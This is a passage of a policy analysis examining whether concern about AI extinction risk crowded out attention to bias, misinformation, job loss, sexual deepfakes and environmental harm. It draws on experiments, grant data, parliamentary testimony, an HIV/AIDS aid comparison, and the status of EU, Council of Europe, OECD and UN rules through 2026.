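The critics also did not distinguish between distracting the public and distracting governments. Members of the public might worry less about bias after reading about extinction, and governments might devote less time, money or law-making to bias after taking up extinction. The evidence for the two differs, and crowding out is more likely in governments, because people can worry about several risks at once but ministers have limited time.

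### Share, amount and what would have happened anyway

Suppose a parliamentary committee spends 100 hours on AI in one year, 50 of them on bias. After a scare about extinction, it spends 200 hours on AI the next year, 60 of them on bias. Bias's share of the time has fallen from 50% to 30%, but the committee has spent ten more hours on it. A campaigner who looks at shares and a sceptic who looks at hours can therefore disagree about whether extinction crowded out bias without either being wrong.

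They would still need to know how many hours the committee would have spent on bias without the scare. If the answer is 80, the scare took 20 hours away from bias, even though the total for bias went up. If interest in AI would otherwise have faded and left bias with only 20 hours, the scare added 40. Nobody can observe that second year without the scare, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence from experiments, statistical models or comparisons with other subjects.

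This also limits the usual tools of agenda-setting research. Baumgartner and his collaborators measure shares of attention, which always add up to 100%. Applied to AI harms alone, their method would confirm the critics' claim automatically, because any rise in the share for extreme risks would lower the share for other harms. It would be fairer to count AI harms as part of everything a parliament does, since the 100 extra hours might come from fisheries or pensions.

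### What people worry about after reading about extinction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, used three experiments to test the part of the claim that concerns the public. They reported the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, for a total of 10,800 different people.

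The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. Participants in later studies also rated how likely these outcomes were in the next ten years and how large their impact would be.

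The table gives the estimated effect of reading the headlines about existential risk. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the p-values include a correction for multiple testing.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
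| Capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
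| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about extinction slightly raised people's estimates of how capable AI is of causing it. They mostly did not change people's views of immediate harms, except in February, when they made people think AI more capable of causing those too. In every group of the June study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

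One of the ten results supports the critics. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, and the corrected p-value missed the usual threshold by a thousandth. The drop did not appear in the larger June sample, which is a good reason to treat it as a fluke, but Hoes and Gilardi changed two things between the studies. Participants in May rated one randomly chosen statement for each type of outcome, while those in June rated all of them. The June sample also had no Britons, so it could not show whether people in Britain, which hosted the summit, react differently from Americans. Hoes and Gilardi report in the text that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more accurate than their title.

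There is other evidence that extinction doesn't dominate people's thinking. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers want stronger AI regulation and advise campaigners to seek it by talking about everyday concerns.

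Experts also do not divide neatly into two camps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists, who each chose the three risks out of 24 that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Evenly spread answers would have given each risk 12.5%. The most common choices were weapons and cyber attacks (26.8%), concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). The summit's scope document put weapons and cyber attacks at the top of its agenda, assigned disinformation to other forums and did not list concentration of power.

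The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites Hoes and Gilardi's result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The review article *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether it occurs in institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

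The experiments seem to leave open whether attention to extreme risks distracts officials from other harms, for two reasons. Participants could give every harm a nine out of ten, whereas a civil servant who spends a week on loss of control cannot spend the same week on hiring algorithms. The experiments also tested the wrong people for this purpose. Warnings of extinction reached the summit's agenda through scientists, executives and a prime minister who listened to them, rather than through voters, who may care little for such warnings. A distraction could therefore affect a few dozen officials without changing the average opinion of the 10,800 participants.

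### Laws, searches and grants in the first months

Washington's response in the months just after the alarm over extinction suggests that the subject had not taken over the agenda. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the dangers of advanced models, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress from both parties introduced joint bills on workers' rights, election interference, deepfakes and liability for AI-generated content. Introducing a bill takes little effort, and a broad order may enforce nothing, but politicians had clearly not forgotten these subjects.

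The summit's programme is the better example for the critics, but a summit has a special reason to choose risks that cross borders. When environment ministers meet internationally, they tend to discuss the climate and leave litter to local councils, even if their voters complain more about litter.

Google searches give a rough measure of public interest over the same period. One simple statistical model of searches from January 2022 to late 2023 assumes that interest in AI as a whole drives interest in both existential risk and each other topic. The table gives estimates of how much one extra standard deviation of interest in existential risk raises or lowers interest in each other topic, also in standard deviations. An effect of 0.3 moves a topic from an average week to one busier than about 62% of weeks.

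| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Change in searches after the alarm of spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender, a linguist critical of AI hype | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to +0.30 | −0.5 |
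| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |

The full model covers 14 topics, people and organisations. The estimated effect is indistinguishable from zero for ten of them, positive for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, and negative for AI ethics and copyright. The two negative results are the same kind of case as the committee with 60 hours on bias. People searched for AI ethics and copyright far more after the alarm than before, but the model estimates they would have searched even more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

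Bender's result suggests how attention to extreme risks might help critics of that focus. When a famous scientist warns of extinction, journalists look for someone who disagrees, and the sceptic can then raise other concerns. The model estimates that interest in existential risk increased searches for Bender more than searches for Stuart Russell or Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the people best known for warning about it. Whittaker, Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also gained Twitter followers in jumps around the time of the alarm. Something similar may have happened with the summit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told PoliticsHome that its scope had widened over the summer, after feedback, to include subjects such as misinformation.

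The model is still weak evidence, because it wrongly assumes that the unmeasured influences on each topic are independent. A single news story can lead people to search for both extinction and a critic on the same day, and the model would treat the first search as a cause of the second. Searches for copyright are a poor measure of anything to do with AI, because people search for it for many other reasons. Searches and follower counts also measure curiosity, and governments do not assign officials on that basis.

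Grants are closer to what Buolamwini meant by resources. The Ford Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation are among the main American funders of groups working on AI's present harms. The table shows their grants to three of the best-known groups. Each annual figure is the total grant divided by its length in years.

| Funder | Recipient | Grant in 2021 | Grant in 2023 | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
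| Ford | Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over five years | $1.33 million over three years | $114,000, then $443,000 |
| Ford | Distributed AI Research Institute | $1 million over three years | $1.1 million over two years | $333,000, then $550,000 |
| MacArthur | AI for the People | $200,000 over two years | $350,000 over two years | $100,000, then $175,000 |

Ford made both of its 2023 grants in August, well after the alarm began. The first row exaggerates the increase, because Ford had also given the Algorithmic Justice League about $200,000 in each of the two years before 2021. In 2023 MacArthur gave the same group a new $500,000 grant, but it does not seem to have made another to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which it had given $1 million in 2021. On 1 November 2023, as delegates met at Bletchley Park, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on present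 harms, without saying over what period. In October 2025 another group of ten, including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme.

Funding for AI ethics did not dry up, as the worst version of the fear had it, but the grants don't rule out a smaller loss. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so some of the 2023 money may have been on its way before the alarm. Three well-known groups are also a small and probably lucky sample. And Ford and MacArthur had never been the main funders of research on extinction, so they had nothing to move from one cause to the other. The two causes largely have different donors, which protects each from losing money to the other. A government department has a single budget and a single minister, so if crowding out happens anywhere, one would expect it there.

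### What a minister told the House of Lords

On 28 November 2023, less than four weeks after the summit, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee questioned Viscount Camrose, the British minister for AI, about whether attention to extreme risks was crowding out attention to other harms (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Baroness Stowell, the chair, asked whether the government had moved "very much to safety first" since its white paper in March. Camrose acknowledged that it had, explaining that so much of his department's effort had gone into the taskforce, the institute and the summit that much of what ministers said was necessarily about safety.

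This is about as close as one gets to an eyewitness account of crowding out, from a person with no reason to invent it, but the subject that lost attention was innovation. Camrose and Stowell were comparing the autumn's safety talk with the spring's optimism, when ministers had presented AI mainly as an opportunity. Bias had not been at the centre of government policy in March either, so the summit cannot have displaced it from there.

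In another exchange, more relevant to societal harms, Baroness Harding noted that the institute had £400 million and asked for the budget of the central risk function, a team in the same department that watched for all kinds of AI risk and supported the regulators. Lizzie Greenhalgh, the official in charge of AI regulation, did not know the specific budget, but she praised the team and offered to write to the committee. One official's memory is weak evidence, but ministers and officials had the institute's total ready and not the budget of the team with the broader task.

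The government had also ended two advisory groups that year, the AI Council and the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Camrose said that the members' terms had ended and that a body that met quarterly was too slow for AI. The Bishop of Leeds asked who would now represent ethics. Camrose did not know how many ethicists the new institute had. Sam Cannicott, another official, said that the institute would need ethicists for its work on manipulation and trust, and that two former members of the ethics board already worked closely with it.

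Cannicott also described how money for extreme risks could help with ordinary ones. Until then, he said, only the companies could properly examine their own advanced models. The institute would give the government an independent view, which would inform its work on all AI risks. This helps a regulator who has to judge a product built on one of those models, but not the regulator of a simple scoring system for loans.

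The committee published its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, in February 2024. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the peers judged apocalyptic concerns exaggerated, though they did not rule out a catastrophe, and said such concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. Their examples of near-term dangers were cyber attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. The summit had also listed cyber attacks, so the peers' complaint was mainly about loss of control and extinction. They were asking for attention to crime and security at least as much as to discrimination.

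### When AIDS took over health aid

AI policy is too young to show how one dominant cause affects others over decades, but health aid has a longer record. From the late 1990s, rich countries greatly increased their spending on HIV/AIDS in poorer ones, and people who worked on other diseases complained in much the same terms as the critics of 2023.

In 2008 the American political scientist Jeremy Shiffman published a test of the complaint, using OECD records of what donors committed from 1992 to 2005 to AIDS, population (mainly family planning), other infectious diseases and general health systems. The Center for Global Development's *Is Donor Spending on AIDS a "Gross Misallocation of Resources"?* (2008) gives his main figures in 2004 dollars. The last two rows are calculated from the first two.

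| | 1992–93 | 2003–05 |
|---|---|---|
| Total health aid | $2.7 billion | $11.1 billion |
| Share for AIDS | About 5% | About 30% |
| Amount for AIDS | About $0.1 billion | About $3.3 billion |
| Amount for everything else | About $2.6 billion | About $7.8 billion |

Health aid for causes other than AIDS fell by a quarter as a share of the total but tripled in value. Aid for other infectious diseases and for health systems grew, while aid for family planning shrank in real terms. Shiffman concluded that AIDS funding probably did displace other aid, but that growth in total aid softened the effect.

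The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, replied that no one could tell from his figures what donors would have done without AIDS. The money might have gone to other diseases, or the drama of the epidemic might have made governments more generous about health in general, in which case other causes would have received less without it. The Center also pointed out that aid for health systems was growing fastest in absolute terms at the end of the period, possibly because donors had found they couldn't run AIDS programmes without functioning clinics.

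Economists later compared recipient countries over time to see whether those that received more money for AIDS then received less for other things. They found that AIDS funding crowded out aid for malaria and health systems but not aid for tuberculosis.

*'Show me the money'* (Carroll, Ruzgar and colleagues, 2024) extends the record to 2019 for the United States, the largest donor. American health aid rose from $1.5 billion in 2000 to $8.3 billion in 2007, and the paper identifies AIDS as the main driver because the total rose so closely with AIDS funding. Most of the AIDS money was therefore probably new. Over the same period, the share for health systems fell from 34% to 4%. Funding for health systems had a median of $615 million a year and showed no significant trend between 1995 and 2019. But 34% of the 2000 total is about $510 million and 4% of the 2007 total is about $330 million, so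 health systems seem to have received less money in 2007 than in 2000, as well as a smaller share.

Growth in the total is the first thing to consider in judging whether the same will happen with AI. Other health causes had some protection because total health funding quadrupled. Attention to AI as a whole has also grown greatly since 2022, which may be why bills on deepfakes and grants for AI ethics could increase alongside concern about extinction. If interest in AI fell, or if governments had to cut their technology budgets, competition would become harsher. Even growth may not protect every cause, since funding for family planning shrank while the total was still rising.

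The health figures also show that funding for a problem can go unmeasured when the problem has no category of its own. Chronic conditions such as heart disease, diabetes and cancer cause a large and growing share of deaths in poorer countries. Until 2018 the OECD's database had no category for them, so nobody could tell from it how much donors gave. For 2019, after the category was added, the United States reported $51,000, while every other G7 country reported more than $5 million.

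## What happened to the harms left to other forums

In 2023 the British government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to domestic policy and four international forums: the OECD, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The scope document for its AI summit did not mention sexual deepfakes or AI's environmental impact, and governments have since had to deal with both.

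Three years later, none of the four processes has produced a rule that binds a company. Most of the binding rules came from parliaments, and the EU has postponed its rules that matter most for bias.

### The OECD, GPAI and the Hiroshima process

GPAI merged into the OECD in mid-2024, less than a year after the scope document named it. France and Canada had led its founding in 2020, and one of its expert working groups covered the future of work. That group was the closest thing the four processes had to a body for job loss. The merger made sense, since many countries belonged to both organisations and the OECD already housed GPAI's secretariat, but some of GPAI's work lost its official backing. GPAI's *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (2025) carries a notice that neither organisation's members had approved it, because GPAI had planned it before the merger.

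The OECD's main text on the subject is its 2019 AI Principles, which its members revised in May 2024 to cover misinformation and environmental sustainability more directly. Governments that adopt the principles make a political commitment, not a legal one. The OECD's current programme includes data on computing capacity and investment, and a policy toolkit for countries outside the partnership. A summit host had passed work to the OECD in 2023, and the programme now also includes a contribution to the Trusted AI Commons, one of the products of the 2026 New Delhi summit.

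The Hiroshima process had a promising start because the G7's code of conduct of October 2023 covered bias as well as weapons and cyber attacks. In February 2025 the OECD opened a system for companies to report how they follow the code. By 4 May 2026, 25 organisations had published reports, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by the Washington research group CAIDP. The OECD publishes their answers in full, but participation is voluntary and does not show compliance with any other framework.

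In May 2026 the OECD (2026) relaunched the system with a simpler form for small and medium-sized firms. This could matter for bias, since many companies that sell hiring or scoring software are small, but only if they want to take part. Brookings noted that the G7's leaders did not mention the process in their texts from Évian a month later. They did adopt a declaration on children's safety online, which included coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

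### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. In May 2024 it adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, a framework convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries that join must protect equality, privacy and democratic processes when public authorities use AI, and must give people a way to seek redress. The treaty comes closest, of the four processes' results, to what the British government's argument required.

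The convention is not yet in force. According to the Council of Europe, five signatories must ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe member states, and it then takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed. There are 21 signatories. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced, and no other signatory had done so by 23 October, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Even if four more had ratified the next day, the convention could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

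The EU's ratification does not count towards the three member states, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. No EU country has signed separately. The three must therefore come from the 15 other member states that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Britain signed on the first possible day, 5 September 2024, but had not ratified more than two years later. The British government had relied on the Council of Europe to deal with bias, and could have done more to help it.

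Even once in force, the convention will be weaker for private companies than for public authorities. Each country must address the risks from private companies, but it can either apply the treaty's own obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the obligations and Ukraine the other measures. A job applicant unfairly rejected by a private employer's software might therefore have a treaty right in Norway but only a vaguer protection in Ukraine.

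The EU declared that it would apply the convention to companies through its AI Act. Ten weeks after the EU ratified the convention, an amendment took effect that postponed the parts of the Act most relevant to discrimination.

### The harms one by one

The table shows what each harm had gained by December 2026, whether from the forums named in 2023 or from anyone else.

| Harm | Forum or body | Rule or text | Force | Status in December 2026 |
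|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | EU; Council of Europe | AI Act duties for high-risk uses; convention | Binding once they apply | Duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028; convention not in force |
| Misinformation | EU; OECD | Deepfake disclosure; risk duties for large platforms; OECD principles | EU rules binding, principles voluntary | EU rules in effect |
| Job loss | UN scientific panel; Council of Europe's assembly | Assessments and resolutions | None | No international rule on job loss |
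| Sexual deepfakes | EU; national parliaments; G7 | Ban on "nudification" apps; criminal laws; G7 declaration | Laws binding, declaration voluntary | EU ban in effect since 2 December 2026 |
| Environmental cost | EU; UN scientific panel | Reporting on energy use; planned UN brief | Binding for reporting only | Reporting in effect; no common measure of AI's total impact |

The EU's AI Act classes AI used for purposes such as hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk. Developers of these systems must check their data for bias, keep records, manage risks and ensure a person can overrule the system. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, moved them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). For AI built into products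 with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties now begin on 2 August 2028.

The delay's effects will probably outlast those 16 months, because the Act largely exempts systems already on sale when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that sells a hiring tool in 2027 and leaves its design mostly unchanged may avoid the duties for years.

Older laws still protect people in the EU from some of the harms that the summits left out. The Bletchley Park summit's definition of frontier AI excluded systems such as loan scoring. Five weeks after the summit, on 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the practices of the German credit agency Schufa. It held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision, which data protection law restricts, if lenders rely on it heavily. This interpretation of a 2016 law gave people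 more protection against loan scoring.

In the United States, states and cities have acted against discrimination by AI while the federal government has pulled back. New York City has enforced a requirement for bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023, and Illinois has barred employers from using AI that discriminates since January 2026. In April 2025, however, President Trump told federal agencies to give the lowest priority to cases of "disparate impact", in which a neutral-looking rule harms one group much more than another. Algorithms usually discriminate in this way because disparate impact doesn't require intent.

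Efforts to regulate sexual deepfakes have been far more successful. The EU's ban on nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images, began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, December 2026). It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025, included the delay for high-risk uses but not this ban. Legislators added the ban after a scandal in January 2026, when users of the social network X used its chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs.

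National parliaments had already acted on sexual deepfakes. South Korea made it a crime to possess or watch them in September 2024, after reports that students were sharing fake images of classmates. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act by 409 to 2 in April 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

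Misinformation lies somewhere in between. The AI Act's transparency rules, which took effect on 2 August 2026, require people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Advertisers will probably comply, but foreign propagandists will not. The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections and public debate whether or not AI is involved. General rules against false statements are much harder to write because somebody has to decide what is false, and governments that try soon face accusations of censorship.

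Job loss has led to almost nothing beyond written statements. The Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* page reports that its Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, adopted a resolution on 2 October 2026 calling for protection of workers. The resolution is not binding. The closest thing to a binding rule on job loss is an EU directive on platform work, such as food delivery, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. It limits how apps may monitor, manage and dismiss workers, but does nothing for people whom software has replaced.

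One difficulty is that nobody knows how many jobs are at risk. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) finds that research does not yet support a clear conclusion about AI's effects on the labour market. It notes that over 60% of the jobs people held in 2018 had not existed in 1945. But it adds that new work is not automatically good or widely available, and that people early in their careers may be exposed. It is also unclear what a rule would forbid, since few governments want to ban companies from saving labour. The usual remedies are training, taxes and unemployment benefits, which labour and finance ministries control.

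There is a similar gap in the evidence on AI's environmental effects. The panel lists growing demand for energy, water and minerals, as well as emissions and electronic waste, but finds no standard way to measure them over a system's whole life. EU law requires larger data centres to report their energy use and developers of general-purpose models to document how much energy each model consumes, but these duties set no limit on consumption. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has urged that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030, but he cannot make companies do so.

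Governments can limit data centres without new AI rules. Singapore held back new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and Amsterdam stopped approving them for about a year from July 2019. Both decisions came before the first AI summit.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN is the most important addition to the forums named in 2023. In August 2025 its members agreed by consensus to set up a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members with three-year terms and calls for an annual report and shorter briefs on particular subjects. The panel may assess the risks, benefits and other effects of AI, but it may not prescribe policy. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may cover military uses. The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year.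 Its subjects include human rights, the social and economic effects of AI, and help for countries that lack the technology, so its remit is far wider than the first summit's.

The panel has few resources. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions. The panel's first report acknowledges four donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy. Officials from the UN's technology office run the secretariat, with rapporteurs on loan from other UN bodies. The panel first met in March 2026 and delivered its report about three months later, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings.

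The panel's report covers all five of the harms in the table. It documents the spread of sexual deepfakes and the harm they do to women and children, and describes people gradually losing a shared set of facts as AI makes persuasive content easy to produce. It is weaker on what to do. The panel found more than 40 types of governance instrument but little evidence that any of them work, and it plans briefs on that question, on the environment and on child safety. The panel's own list of gaps suggests that much of the science on jobs and the environment is still missing, although Guterres said at the launch that "the science is here" (UN News, 2026).

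The panel is also closely linked to the first summit. One of its two chairs, Yoshua Bengio, leads the International AI Safety Report, which the panel cites several times. Participants in a July 2026 Brookings discussion saw the two reports converging on the same issues, including labour markets, biosecurity and deepfake harassment. The summit's scientific work seems to have helped the UN's broader effort here, whatever effect its agenda had elsewhere.

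The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. No negotiated agreement on priorities was due that year. The dialogue instead produced a summary written by its two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

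The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the chairs saw "emerging convergence". These were AI's promise for development, the gap between countries with and without the technology, human rights and especially children's safety, and international cooperation. None of the four summaries mentions discrimination, misinformation or jobs by name. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments evidently worry more about missing out on AI than about its harms, and inviting more governments gives that worry more weight.

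Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, welcome the range of participants, with more than half of the written submissions coming from Asia and Africa. Their main objection is that the UN has no authority to turn talk into enforceable commitments, even though researchers have documented many of the harms for years. They propose separating questions that still need discussion from well-documented harms, and demanding mandatory disclosures from companies about those harms. This would help with bias and sexual deepfakes, but less with job loss, because the panel cannot yet say what that harm will look like.

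Calling the United States absent is slightly too strong, since a White House adviser spoke in Geneva. But the American government had objected to the panel itself. According to Inquirer Plus, a US representative said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, seven weeks before the Geneva summit. Its chairs must consult governments beforehand to agree "common understandings" on priorities. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue is permanent yet. The General Assembly may decide whether they continue when it reviews its wider digital agreement, in the session that begins in September 2027.

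### Why some harms gained rules and others only text

The order of events suggests that the Bletchley Park summit did not cause most of the trouble in other forums. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024, seven months after the summit. The Council of Europe finished its treaty in May 2024. If the attention to frontier risks had drawn effort away from these negotiations, they should have stalled in the winter after the summit, but governments completed them. The trouble came in 2025 and 2026, after the summits had moved on to other subjects.

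The critics' best evidence is what the EU chose to postpone. The Digital Omnibus delayed the duties for high-risk uses, which cover bias, but not the rules for general-purpose models, including the most advanced ones. This looks a lot like the 2023 ranking of frontier risks above harms such as bias, but two more ordinary explanations account for it fairly well. The rules for models had applied since August 2025, before the Commission proposed any delay, and it is easier to postpone a duty that has not begun. Those rules also fall mostly on a few large developers, many of them American, whereas the high-risk duties would reach thousands of European businesses.

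European politicians had become anxious about those businesses. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that Europe was falling behind economically, partly because of regulation. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in the rules for high-risk uses and general-purpose models. They got a 16-month delay for most high-risk uses and none for the models. Companies also complained that technical standards explaining how to comply were late. Participants in the Brookings discussion counted the approval of the first such standard as one of the achievements of summer 2026.

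It is hard to tell how much the lobbying mattered, since companies and finance ministers wanted much the same thing. Legislators faced little organised opposition to the nudification ban, because few respectable companies would defend such apps in public, and they added it to the same law that delayed protection against bias. Parliament and governments therefore had time for societal harms in 2026, but they were willing to act only where the cost to industry was small. Attention to extreme risks can't easily explain that pattern.

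The type of harm also mattered. The victim of a sexual deepfake can recognise it, and there is usually someone to prosecute. Rejected job applicants need statistics on many other applicants to prove bias, and the employer holds that data. National law can address both harms, but it can address deepfakes much more easily. The expectation that a crisis would do little for harms left off the summit's agenda also needs revising, because the Grok scandal was a sudden, visible event involving sexual deepfakes. Biased hiring lacks such an event.

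The absence of a lead agency probably explains more in the case of jobs and the environment. For frontier risks, Britain has an institute whose staff publish results, advise ministers and can make the case for a larger budget. No comparable body anywhere has both job loss from AI as its main task and the power to act on it. The UN's resolution only encourages UN agencies to take the panel's work into account within their existing mandates. The newest international organisation in the field is China's World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July 2026. It focuses mainly on spreading the technology.

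The 2023 agenda may deserve some blame here, because the British government, as host, referred three harms to other forums without setting a deadline, offering them money or asking for a report at the next summit. It did ask scientists to report back on frontier AI, and they delivered an interim report in time for Seoul. A similar request to the OECD about bias or jobs would have required very little, and if the OECD had missed the deadline, other governments would at least have known by 2024 that the division of labour was not working.
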